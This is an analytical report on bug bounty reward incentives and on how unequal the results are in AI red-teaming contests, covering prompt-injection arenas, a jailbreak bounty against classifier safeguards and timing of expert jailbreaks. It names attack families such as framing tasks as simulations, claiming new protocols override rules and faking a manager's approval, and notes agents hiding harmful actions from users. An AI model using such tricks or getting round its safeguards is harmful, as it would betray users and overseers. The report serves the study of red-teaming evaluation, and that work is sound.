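Google's experience shows how much severity matters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported to the company's main programme and its cloud offshoot in 2023 and 2024. It counted several reports of the same flaw as one bug. Most of its authors worked at Google. In July 2024, Google raised rewards for its most sensitive systems by about 200%, taking the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010, but hardly changed those for the least sensitive.

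The number of bugs per month rose by about 37%. Measured against the average payment per bug, this gives an elasticity of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.45, close to the HackerOne estimate. The most valuable bugs responded far more strongly:

- For top-tier bugs, those in systems where a flaw could have global impact, the elasticity was 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44).
- For high-merit reports, which Google's reviewers had marked as exceptional, it was 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00).
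- For bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, it was 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65).

Another version of the paper gives 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) for high-merit reports and 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) for high severity. In both versions, the interval for high-merit reports includes values below 1, so the number of these reports may have increased by a smaller percentage than the reward. The severity figures suggest the extra money mainly drew attention to sensitive systems and did less to increase the number of dangerous flaws found.

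The elasticity estimate of 7.24 is based on very few bugs. The monthly averages correspond to about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. The monthly rate therefore rose tenfold, while the average payment rose by 124%. When changes are this large, elasticity also depends on how it is calculated. A calculation with logarithms, which treat rises and falls symmetrically, gives about 2.9 from the same averages. That is still a strong response, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effect of another large raise.

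### Who responded to the money

Higher rewards did not bring Google more new researchers, but a small group who joined after the change found unusually many bugs in their first six months. No single outlier accounted for the difference. Veterans, meaning anyone who had reported to the programme before the change, found fewer bugs overall but were the main source of the increase in high-value bugs, which suggests that they had turned to harder targets.

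Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using Google's products, or hunt as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that hardly affects how much they report. Professional researchers treat hunting as a major source of income and choose their targets accordingly. Because most participants are incidental, higher pay has little effect on the total number of bugs found, but it has a strong effect on how many are found of the kind that take professional effort.

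The distinction fits the results, but the study did not observe it directly because it had no information on anyone's hours, experience or work for other programmes. The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, worked harder because the pay was better, or switched from a competitor. The first two would increase the total amount of effective bug hunting, while switching would only move it from another company to Google.

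It is also uncertain how much of the increase was due to the money. Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of finds jumped in July 2024 or started to grow faster from then on. The number of top-tier bugs did both, while high-merit reports clearly changed only in their growth rate. For all bugs combined and for severe bugs, neither change was statistically significant. Bugs can take months to find, so a real effect might not appear as a sudden jump, and six months of data leave little chance of detecting a gradual effect.

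Google also launched a separate cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity alone may have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, top-tier and high-merit finds still rose, but the increase in total finds largely disappeared. That December, a large grant to a small group of top researchers drew them away from ordinary bug hunting, which further complicates the comparison. The team also could not measure how many bugs Google's changing software contained at any time.

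Even the average payment is an imperfect measure of the incentive. In two Google programmes that did not change their published rewards, the average payment per bug rose by 76%, presumably because the mix of bugs or the reviewers' decisions changed. An elasticity based on average payments therefore reflects both what hunters found and what Google offered them.

In late 2025, the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs found in the main programme tapered off. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may already have found the easier ones. By then, competitors had raised their rewards and AI tools for bug hunting had spread, so the later figures are weak evidence about the lasting effect of the programme's own raise.

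### Recruiting an elite or a crowd

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the bounty records about whom to recruit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* concluded from the chapter *Fixing a Hole* that many organisations would do better to hire in-house researchers and penetration testers, who attack systems under contract. If a small elite does most of the useful work, a company can employ those people and avoid sorting through everyone else's reports. Trail of Bits also thinks the chapter offers little encouragement to companies considering a bounty, but it is a security consultancy and sells an alternative.

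Maillart and colleagues would put recruiting newcomers ahead of keeping hunters who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its 2016 bounty programme to select and hire a core group of experts. In their view, this treats researchers as substitutes, as if a company could buy one good hunter's labour in place of many people's, when they are complements who find different things. They also worry that people with no hope of a job would stop taking part. The Wooyun study led to similar but milder advice. According to Route Fifty's *More white hats improve security, researchers demonstrate* (2015), the researchers urged managers to attract as many white hats as possible rather than focus only on top contributors.

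The argument for a crowd is weakest when it rests on the number of hunters. In the pandemic spring, 84% of valid reports earned nothing, most of them because someone else had reported the bug first, which suggests that not every new recruit brought distinct ideas. Newcomers also submit only a modest share of reports in normal years, so a programme probably could not replace its experienced hunters with beginners. At Google, the extra high-value bugs came from veterans and a few exceptional arrivals, while the number of newcomers stayed about the same.

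Hiring a fixed elite has a different weakness, because its members leave or run out of bugs that suit them. An organisation that hired Linux's top reporters on their record might get many who were already past their most productive year. A list of Google's past contributors would not have included its best newcomers. A programme needs to keep looking for new people, mainly because a few of them will turn out to be very good.

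Hunters' estimated response to higher pay supports raising rewards selectively. With an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, a company that doubles every bounty will pay twice as much per bug for only 10% to 20% more bugs, and many of the extra ones may be minor. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) infers from the low elasticity that researchers care more about reputation than the bounty. It concludes that companies can't use higher bounties to make up for anti-spam rules that discourage participation. That may be true of the typical hunter, but a larger reward for the hardest targets seems to have motivated the people Google most wanted.

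HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers are more sensitive to pay than beginners, who are eager for exposure. If so, rich companies could take the best hunters by offering retainers, as Google does, and leave smaller companies with the rest. HackerOne's chief executive, Mårten Mickos, disagreed, arguing that hackers need at least two or three years to earn a strong reputation, so a smaller company can recruit talented people before they become expensive. It would have to find them early, because about three-quarters of newcomers have left by their second year.

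## How unequal the results of AI red-teaming competitions are

Bounty records can't be used to separate skill from effort, mainly because they leave out the searches that found nothing. Organisers of AI red-teaming competitions log failed attempts too. The most informative case is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 participants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attempts.

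### How the Arena worked

Each scenario put an AI agent partway through a routine job, such as checking a user's email or reviewing code. The participant hid instructions in one piece of material that the agent was about to read. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. The agent also had to hide the action from the user in its final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the final answer.

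An attempt was one run of an attack against one model. After seeing the agent's response, the participant chose whether to submit the attempt, and only submitted attempts were judged. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and roughly one in eight submissions passed. The top 50's share of submissions was also about 88%.

The organisers gave each model a different alias for each participant and listed the aliases alphabetically, so the default model was effectively random. Participants could switch models at any time.

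The Arena's results are much more concentrated than most bounty records. If they followed the tail exponent of 1.63 that Maillart and colleagues found on HackerOne, the top 11% of participants would hold about 42% of the finds. Part of the gap may arise because the bounty studies include only people who found something, while some of the Arena's 464 participants may never have broken a model. But even if half of them hadn't, the top 50 would be 22% of the successful participants, and the HackerOne exponent would give that group only about 55% of the finds.

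### Whether the top 50 were better or busier

Suppose the 50 participants who made the most attempts were also the 50 who achieved the most breaks. They would have made about 239,000 attempts and achieved 7,600 breaks, while the other 414 participants would have made about 32,600 attempts and achieved 1,040 breaks. Both groups would have succeeded on about 3.2% of their attempts. The top group would have averaged 152 breaks each and the rest 2.5 only because the top group averaged 4,780 attempts each and the rest 79.

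That points to effort. The two waves that count towards the results took place over two weeks, so the top 50 averaged about 340 attempts a day each, or nearly six hours a day at one attempt a minute. Dziemian (2026) also stresses effort in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, noting that breaks came at a roughly constant rate throughout and that more work always produced more of them. The paper itself attributes the concentration to "a small number of skilled participants", but the equal shares do not show this.

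The inference from equal shares is fragile, though, because the published figure is approximate and the other participants' share is so small that small errors matter. If the top 50 really had 90% of the breaks and 86% of the attempts, their attempts succeeded almost one and a half times as often as everyone else's.

The 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most breaks. If the two lists shared no names, the people with the most breaks would have made at most 12% of the attempts and succeeded at least 23% of the time. The average success rate on even the weakest model was 8.5%, so the lists probably overlap heavily. But a handful of very efficient attackers could still be on the second list and not the first. A group average can also hide such attackers, since a top 50 that succeeds 3.2% of the time may include one person at 10% and many at 2%.

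A more serious objection is that stronger attackers may choose harder targets. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a hypothetical example, experts succeed twice as often as novices on both an easy model (8% vs. 4% of attempts) and a hard one (2% vs. 1%). If the novices make two-thirds of their attempts on the easy model and the experts only one-sixth, both groups have an overall success rate of 3%.

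Leading participants may instead have chosen easy models to collect breaks, in which case a success rate equal to other participants' would overstate their skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 only 12,000, but those totals don't show who made the attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that most models attracted a similar number of participants, between 130 and 160. This makes the models easier to compare but is little help in understanding the participants. On average, each participant tried about four of the 13 models. If each of the top 50 tried all 13, the others tried about three on average. An occasional participant's success rate would then have depended largely on which models they happened to get, while regular participants could try them all and choose which to focus on.

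The constant rate of breaks is weaker evidence for effort than it looks, because participants who found a trick and kept reusing it would produce the same pattern. For several models, breaks began to accumulate faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered effective strategies and were reapplying them. If so, the effect of effort depends on skill, because long hours produce hundreds of breaks only once someone has found a trick. A substitute who worked the same hours without the trick would do much worse.

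Models that are easy to break also account for far more of the total than models that are hard to break. Based on the published rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for roughly 1,670 breaks (19% of the total) and Claude Opus 4.5 for about 60 (less than 1%). The top 50 could still hold 88% of all breaks even if people outside the top 50 had made every Opus break. The 88% figure is therefore almost no evidence of who can break the strongest model, which is what matters for many evaluations.

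A table of each participant's attempts and breaks on every combination of model and scenario would settle the question. An analyst could compare participants on the same target and average the differences with the same weights for everyone. If the top 50's advantage disappeared, effort would be the better explanation. The table needs to separate scenarios as well as models because participants succeeded on 4.8% of attempts against tool-using agents but only 2.5% against coding agents.

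The order of attempts also matters. Counting each person's attempts before their first break on a target, including people who gave up, would keep later reuse of an attack from inflating the score. Comparing only each person's first 80 or so attempts would reduce the effect of practice.

A breakdown of the results by participant and target would be useful, and the data for it exist. Gray Swan shared the full competition dataset with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents contests as a way to learn what dedicated adversaries can find, and the centre plans to use the data to advise on the design of future contests.

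### Scores that run into a ceiling

Gray Swan had run a larger contest a year earlier, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 3.4%, close to the Arena's. Participants attacked some agents directly through chat and others through material the agents read.

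From the final leaderboard alone, the best attackers might seem nearly interchangeable, which is a very different impression from the one the Arena's 88% gives. Gray Swan (2025) lists five people tied for first with 924 breaks each. Sixth place had 910 and tenth place had 835, about 90% of the winning score.

The scoring rules explain why five people tied at 924. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant could score only once for each combination of model and target behaviour, and speed decided ties. The 22 models and 44 behaviours made 968 combinations. Gray Swan does not state the maximum score, but it was probably 924, since five people are unlikely to have stopped there by chance. 924 is 21 times 44, so the organisers may have left out one of the two models they added late.

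Once several people reach the maximum score, their scores can't show who was better. One of the five might have finished days before another, or needed three times as many attempts. Prize money gives some indication of these differences. Fourth place won $9,262 in total and fifth place won $3,659, although both had the same number of breaks and their prizes for overall rank differed by only $250.

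The rest of the gap came from other prizes. Gray Swan paid for weekly rankings, in which speed again broke ties, and gave $300 to the first person to break a given model on all of a week's behaviours. It also paid for examples of models refusing harmless requests, so the money doesn't measure attacking speed alone. Even so, the two probably differed more than their scores did.

Awarding one point per target also affects success rates. Participants gain nothing by breaking an easy target again, so strong attackers in this contest had a reason to move on to harder ones. If 924 was the maximum score, the five leaders had to break every eligible model on every eligible behaviour, and only 1.5% of attempts on the most robust model succeeded. Someone who stopped after a few easy targets could have a higher success rate than any of the leaders.

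The leaderboard excludes repeat breaks of the same target by the same person, but the 62,000 total may include them, so dividing 924 by that total may not give a winner's share of the breaks. Gray Swan paid 161 people, but that number is also a poor measure of concentration because the rules limited the main ranking prizes to the top 100 and set aside $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to succeed.

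The maximum score was even easier to reach in a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held in September 2025. It was a "capture the flag" event, in which players solve set puzzles. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, and 72 solved them all. The median active player solved ten.

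The 72 players who reached the maximum of 11 solves made 792 of the 1,772 solves, or 45%. They were a third of the active players, and no group of that size could have made more. The top 1%, about two people, could make at most 1.2% of the solves, however good they were. In a contest like this, a low top share reflects how few tasks there were and how many people could do them.

The scores don't show that the players' talent falls into two separate groups, although Bozdemir and Bertollo call it bimodal in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*. When more than half the players solve at least ten of 11 tasks, many will cluster near the top even if ability varies smoothly, just as an easy exam produces many perfect marks. Harder tasks might have spread the 72 players out.

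Results on the final task, which required getting past several layers of defence, give some idea of how unequal the results were overall. All 123 entrants who had solved the other ten tasks tried it, and 72 of them (59%) succeeded. Of the 94 other entrants, 47 tried it and two of those (4%) succeeded.

This is better evidence of unequal ability than the Arena's totals because everyone faced the same target, but it doesn't rule out differences in effort. The logs record how often players launched a task, 9.7 times on average, but not how many messages they sent or how many hours they spent. Players who started late may have run out of time. It is also unknown whether the 47 active entrants who never opened the final task could have solved it.

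### What counts as a find

The top attackers' share of the same set of attacks can vary greatly depending on how duplicates are counted. In their study of Google's bounty programme, Wang and colleagues merged reports of the same underlying flaw. Gray Swan's Arena removed an attack only if it matched another character for character and targeted the same model and behaviour, so changing one word was enough to make a new attack.

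| Record | What counts as one find | Credit for reusing a trick | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Google | An underlying flaw | None | No fixed limit |
| Dziemian and colleagues, the Arena | A distinct text that succeeds against a model in a scenario | Counts again if the wording, model or scenario changes | No fixed limit |
| Gray Swan, 2025 leaderboard | A model and behaviour that the person has broken | Counts again only on a new model or behaviour | Apparently 924 |
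| Bozdemir and colleagues, Hack The Box | A solved task | None on the same task | 11 |

One participant might have a single trick that, with small changes of wording, works on 13 models in 20 scenarios, while ten others each find a different weakness and use it once. The first participant would have 260 of the 270 breaks (96%) in the Arena's count, but only one of the 11 underlying flaws (9%).

In the Arena, the largest family of near-identical attacks contained 63 successes, all from one participant. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that people may have made many attempts with a single strategy, but they kept these attempts in the data because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

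Participants in another 2026 competition, the AgentBeats Security Arena, also reused attacks across different kinds of agent. The cloud company Lambda, which ran it with the University of California, Berkeley, grouped 1,433 winning attacks by similarity. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that a meaningful share had the same basic form in different settings. For example, faking a manager's approval to fool an expenses agent is much like inflating an order placed by a supply agent, but a tally that treats each setting separately would count them as two finds.

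Grouping attacks is harder than grouping software bugs. Two bug reports usually describe the same flaw if one patch fixes both. A language model has no faulty line of code to point to, so the number of distinct weaknesses depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Dziemian and colleagues used language models and a clustering program to sort the strategies in the Arena into nearly 1,000 groups and then reduce these to 27. The average attempt used about four of the 27.

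Counting by flaw can understate how much a test depends on one attacker if the groups are too coarse. Most of the 27 strategies had success rates between about 3% and 4.3%, so the choice of strategy does little to predict whether an attack works, and much must depend on the execution. If an analyst counted every attack that impersonates an authority as one flaw, the only person whose version works on the strongest model would get no credit for it.

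Puzzle contests can also make players look more alike than they are by giving the same credit for different finds. In the Hack The Box event, some teams solved the final task without using the feature that its designers had expected them to exploit. The organisers graded the outcome, so they accepted these solutions, and teams that exposed different weaknesses got the same credit.

Research on automated attackers suggests that a raw count of working attacks can be badly misleading. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two programs attacked the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was successfully attacked in 19 of 40 tasks,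 and the other copy in 11.

The test was small, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the result was similar in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the programs mostly reworded a few tricks. Both programs checked for variety, but they measured differences in wording, and one could pass its check by changing capital letters. The Arena's duplicate filter would also have let those changes through. People may vary their attacks more than these programs did, so the size of the problem in human contests is uncertain.

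### Luck and reruns

Unlike most software flaws, an attack on a model may fail when someone repeats it. In the Arena, the organisers ran each attack only once per model because there were so many. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had first broken.

Counting successful attacks without rerunning them inflates the share of breaks credited to people who make many attempts. Suppose one participant makes 1,000 attempts with attacks that each work 1% of the time, and another makes ten with attacks that each work half the time. On average, the first gets ten breaks and the second five, so the first has 67% of the total. If the organiser reran all 15 successful attacks once, the first could expect 0.1 successes and the second 2.5, and the first participant's share would fall to 4%.

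Lucky hits probably don't account for most of the Arena's breaks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the rerun attacks worked again, which would be very unlikely if most had a success rate of 1%. But even with a rerun rate of 50%, some participants' attacks could be much more reliable than others'. An organiser could weight each break by how often it works on repeated runs and publish the top participants' share of the weighted breaks. The weighting would matter most for a system that bans users after a few failures, because unreliable attacks are of little use there.

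Judges make mistakes as well. Most of the Arena's scenarios relied partly on a language model's score for the agent's final answer, and the organisers had not tuned the pass mark on the competition's own data. If a judge wrongly passes even a small fraction of failed submissions, the people who submit the most will be credited with the most false breaks. The 2025 contest let participants appeal to human experts, but they had no reason to appeal when a failed attack was wrongly counted as a success.

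### What happens after a fix

Once a company patches a software bug, the next hunter has to find a different one, but in a contest without patches a participant can reuse one good discovery until the end. This may partly explain why breaks in the Arena kept pace with attempts, while weekly discoveries on HackerOne declined as programmes aged. The lack of patches also favours whoever finds a broad trick early, because each further hour spent using it yields more breaks. If organisers had blocked each trick once someone reported it, the same people might have finished with a much smaller lead.

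However, a fix to a model may leave some wordings of an attack working, so variants that looked like repeats before the fix can then show whether the developer has dealt with the whole class. One practical test would be to group together attacks that a single fix stops. The top attackers' share of finds would then change with each fix, and after a narrow fix the person with the most variants would still have many separate finds.

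### The latest competition

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The competition offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until 2 November, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes.

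Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team the leading models. In the platform's first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the better-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a Melbourne lawyer. Attacks on agents take more technical work to set up, but Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

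The community's size is a poor guide to how many attackers are available. About 15,000 people had joined its online chat server, but fewer than 2,000 took part in the 2025 challenge, and 464 took part in the Arena. Fredrikson says the community's membership has not fallen, although keeping members engaged has taken a lot of work. Both contests offered about $86 in prizes per participant, so the Arena's lower turnout may reflect its smaller prize fund rather than a shrinking pool of attackers.

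If occasional participants did drop out, the usual percentages could mislead. For example, if the 300 least active people had skipped the Arena, the top 50 would have held slightly more than 88% of the breaks, but they would have been 30% of the participants instead of 11%. The results would look less concentrated even though the contest depended on the same people at least as much. Organisers should therefore report the share held by a fixed number of people, such as the top ten or 50, alongside any percentage.

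## What top attackers find that others miss

The top 50 participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made about 88% of the successful attacks, but losing them would reduce an evaluator's coverage only if they find attacks that others miss. Dziemian and colleagues checked whether successful attacks work beyond their original target by looking for families of attacks that worked in many scenarios with hardly any change, and by rerunning a sample of attacks on models other than the one each had first broken.

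### Reusable attack families

To find the families, the researchers converted the text of each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then linked attacks whose lists were very similar. A connected group counted as a family if it covered at least three scenarios, and five groups did.

| What the attacks do | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
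| Present the task as a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Claim that a new protocol replaces the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Use formatting to make false rules look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Assign the model a false set of values | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Begin with harmless material | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

A different person wrote each of the four leading attack families. The largest family worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine of its 13 models. Breaks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered widely reusable attacks, so a single idea can make a model look much weaker.

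This doesn't show that these four people found weaknesses that the other 460 missed. The method groups attacks with very similar text into families, and people rarely write near-identical text independently, so most families were likely to have a single author. Other people may have had the same basic idea as the author of the largest family but worded it differently. Participants used some form of game or simulation in 9,263 attempts, about 340 of which succeeded.

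The four single-author families contain only 98 attacks, less than 4% of the number in the rerun sample. An analyst could measure how much the test depended on their authors by removing each person's attacks and counting the model-scenario combinations that nobody else had broken. Dziemian and colleagues don't report that count. It would probably be low for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants broke in every scenario. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so losing one person could have made a visible difference.

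### Attacks that work on other models

The rerun sample contained up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, or 2,679 in total. The researchers tried them on all 13 models, but skipped attacks that needed images on models that could not process images.

| Model the attacks first broke | Attacks in the sample | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
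| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, the model most susceptible to the sample as a whole, succeeded on Opus 0% of the time. Allowing for rounding, at most one of those 276 attacks worked.

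Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But these attacks may only be stronger versions of common ones, and an attack strong enough to break Opus may also be strong enough to break almost any other model. If so, attackers who failed to break Opus might have succeeded with practice.

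The results mostly fit this simpler explanation. Attacks that had broken more robust models tended to work better on other models. Attacks taken from Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, had success rates of no more than 10% on Opus, even though Anthropic developed both. Attacks that had broken Opus failed fairly often on weaker models, but many successful attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the original model.

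There is also some evidence of specialisation. The strategies with the highest success rates against coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best against agents using other tools or operating a computer. An attacker who does well in one setting may therefore be a poor substitute for a specialist in another.

The high transfer rates may also partly reflect the choice of scenarios. The attacks that broke Opus came from only 13 scenarios, which may have been easy to attack on every model. A fairer comparison would use attacks from the same scenarios for every source model. Participants could also develop an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus, so it would already have worked on several of them.

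Only 44 attacks came from Opus. At that sample size, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%, and the uncertainty is greater if several attacks are variants by the same person. The researchers don't report who wrote the 44 attacks or how skilled those people were, so the attacks could be the work of one top participant or dozens of occasional ones.

For an organiser with little expert time, these results favour attacking the strongest model first and then rerunning the successful attacks on the others. The opposite order would give a misleading picture of the strongest model. But the successful attacks will cover only the scenarios in which the strongest model fails, so the organiser would still need people to test the weaker models on the rest.

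### What 183 active testers found in Anthropic's bounty

The Arena tested models with their external filters turned off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the results when Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a model with strong filters. The filters were two classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous material. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what was and wasn't allowed.

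Anthropic ran the test as a bug bounty through HackerOne. About 800 people applied, and it invited 405 based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They ranged from university professors and experienced contractors to motivated newcomers. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active person, but the researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

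Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on. An answer qualified if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was designed, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had qualified.

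None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, the best report answered five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The group as a whole did better than any individual. At the half-detail standard, even the hardest question was answered in at least four reports, so someone with every report would have had qualifying answers to all ten. This suggests that participants' findings were partly complementary, and that an evaluator who looks only for a universal jailbreak can underestimate what attackers could achieve by sharing.

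However, the pooled result probably overstates the danger. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they seemed harmless, while others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Many high-scoring answers were therefore much less useful than those of a model without safeguards.

One report initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but investigators found a programming error that let the system release up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Because the error was in the software around the classifier, testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it. A participant who tried only new wordings might also have missed it.

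Even so, the bounty did not fully test what the best attackers could do. Participants could earn the full reward with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that would have been impractical for a real product.

An improved version, which Anthropic trained to block chemical-weapons information, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the bounty participants had not attacked this version, and automated tests using known kinds of attack can't show whether a creative person would have found something new.

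### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute has its own specialists attack models and records how long they take. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says its team has broken every frontier model it has tested. The team took about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, which the institute describes as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The UK government says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

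The time needed to get past safeguards varies greatly, even for a single model. In one case, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment by companies, because more capable models are only slightly more robust on average.

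The 40-fold increase arises partly because the team reused an attack on the older model but had to discover one for the newer model. Davies says the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes did not include the time someone else spent finding it. If a working attack on the newer model had been public, the team might have needed only minutes to break that model too.

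The seven-hour figure also comes from people who had been doing this work for two years. The talk gives no time for less experienced attackers, so it is unclear whether the newer safeguard stopped most people or only slowed everyone down. Davies calls attack time a rough measure. His team was developing more sophisticated methods as defences improved, so the increase in time may understate how much harder the models had become to attack with the old methods.

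The institute's specialists also worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers and found, reported and helped fix a number of attacks. This is a reason to doubt that a clean bounty result means nobody can break a system. But the specialists' results can't be compared directly with those of the 183 active participants, because Davies doesn't say which version the institute tested.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

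Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Before the release, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Outside red-teaming organisations then found none either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total effort by governments, private organisations and its own teams at thousands of hours.

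SC Media reports that within a few hours the AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the attack to harmful actions that took several steps, but it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task.

These times can't be used to extend the 2025 trend. The institute had little time for the test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks performed by agents, so it warned that the figures did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its other tests. It is also unclear whether its specialists found something that the bounty participants had missed. The public accounts of the bounty mention only that no universal jailbreak was found, so participants may have found partial ones too.

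Other people reported bypasses soon after the release. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a cybersecurity researcher broke through the filters in less than 48 hours and extracted material on cyberattacks and chemical processes. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for all users.

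The Amazon method was a new way to unlock capabilities that other models already had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor because they allowed only requests that were very unlikely to be harmful, or in some cases ambiguous ones, and it still knew of no universal jailbreak. The company had a commercial interest in this assessment, but it also says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

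Evaluators should judge a top attacker's discovery partly by what an ordinary user could already do without it. A difficult bypass exposes a gap in the filter, but it adds little to an attacker's abilities if it yields only what a weaker model provides.

Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still blocked sensitive work in areas such as virology. Because of these changes, the hours testers spent before the June release are weaker evidence about the later safeguards.

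### Whether stronger safeguards make the elite more important

If only a few people can break a safeguard, a test without those people will find nothing. Suppose that attackers differ only in speed, and that each tenfold increase in speed cuts the number of people who can match it to a tenth. Out of 400 testers, 200 can break the old safeguard in the time allowed. If a new one takes everybody 40 times as long, only about five can break it. With half the testers removed at random, about 100 people would still break the old safeguard, but removing those five would be enough for the new one to pass the test unbroken.

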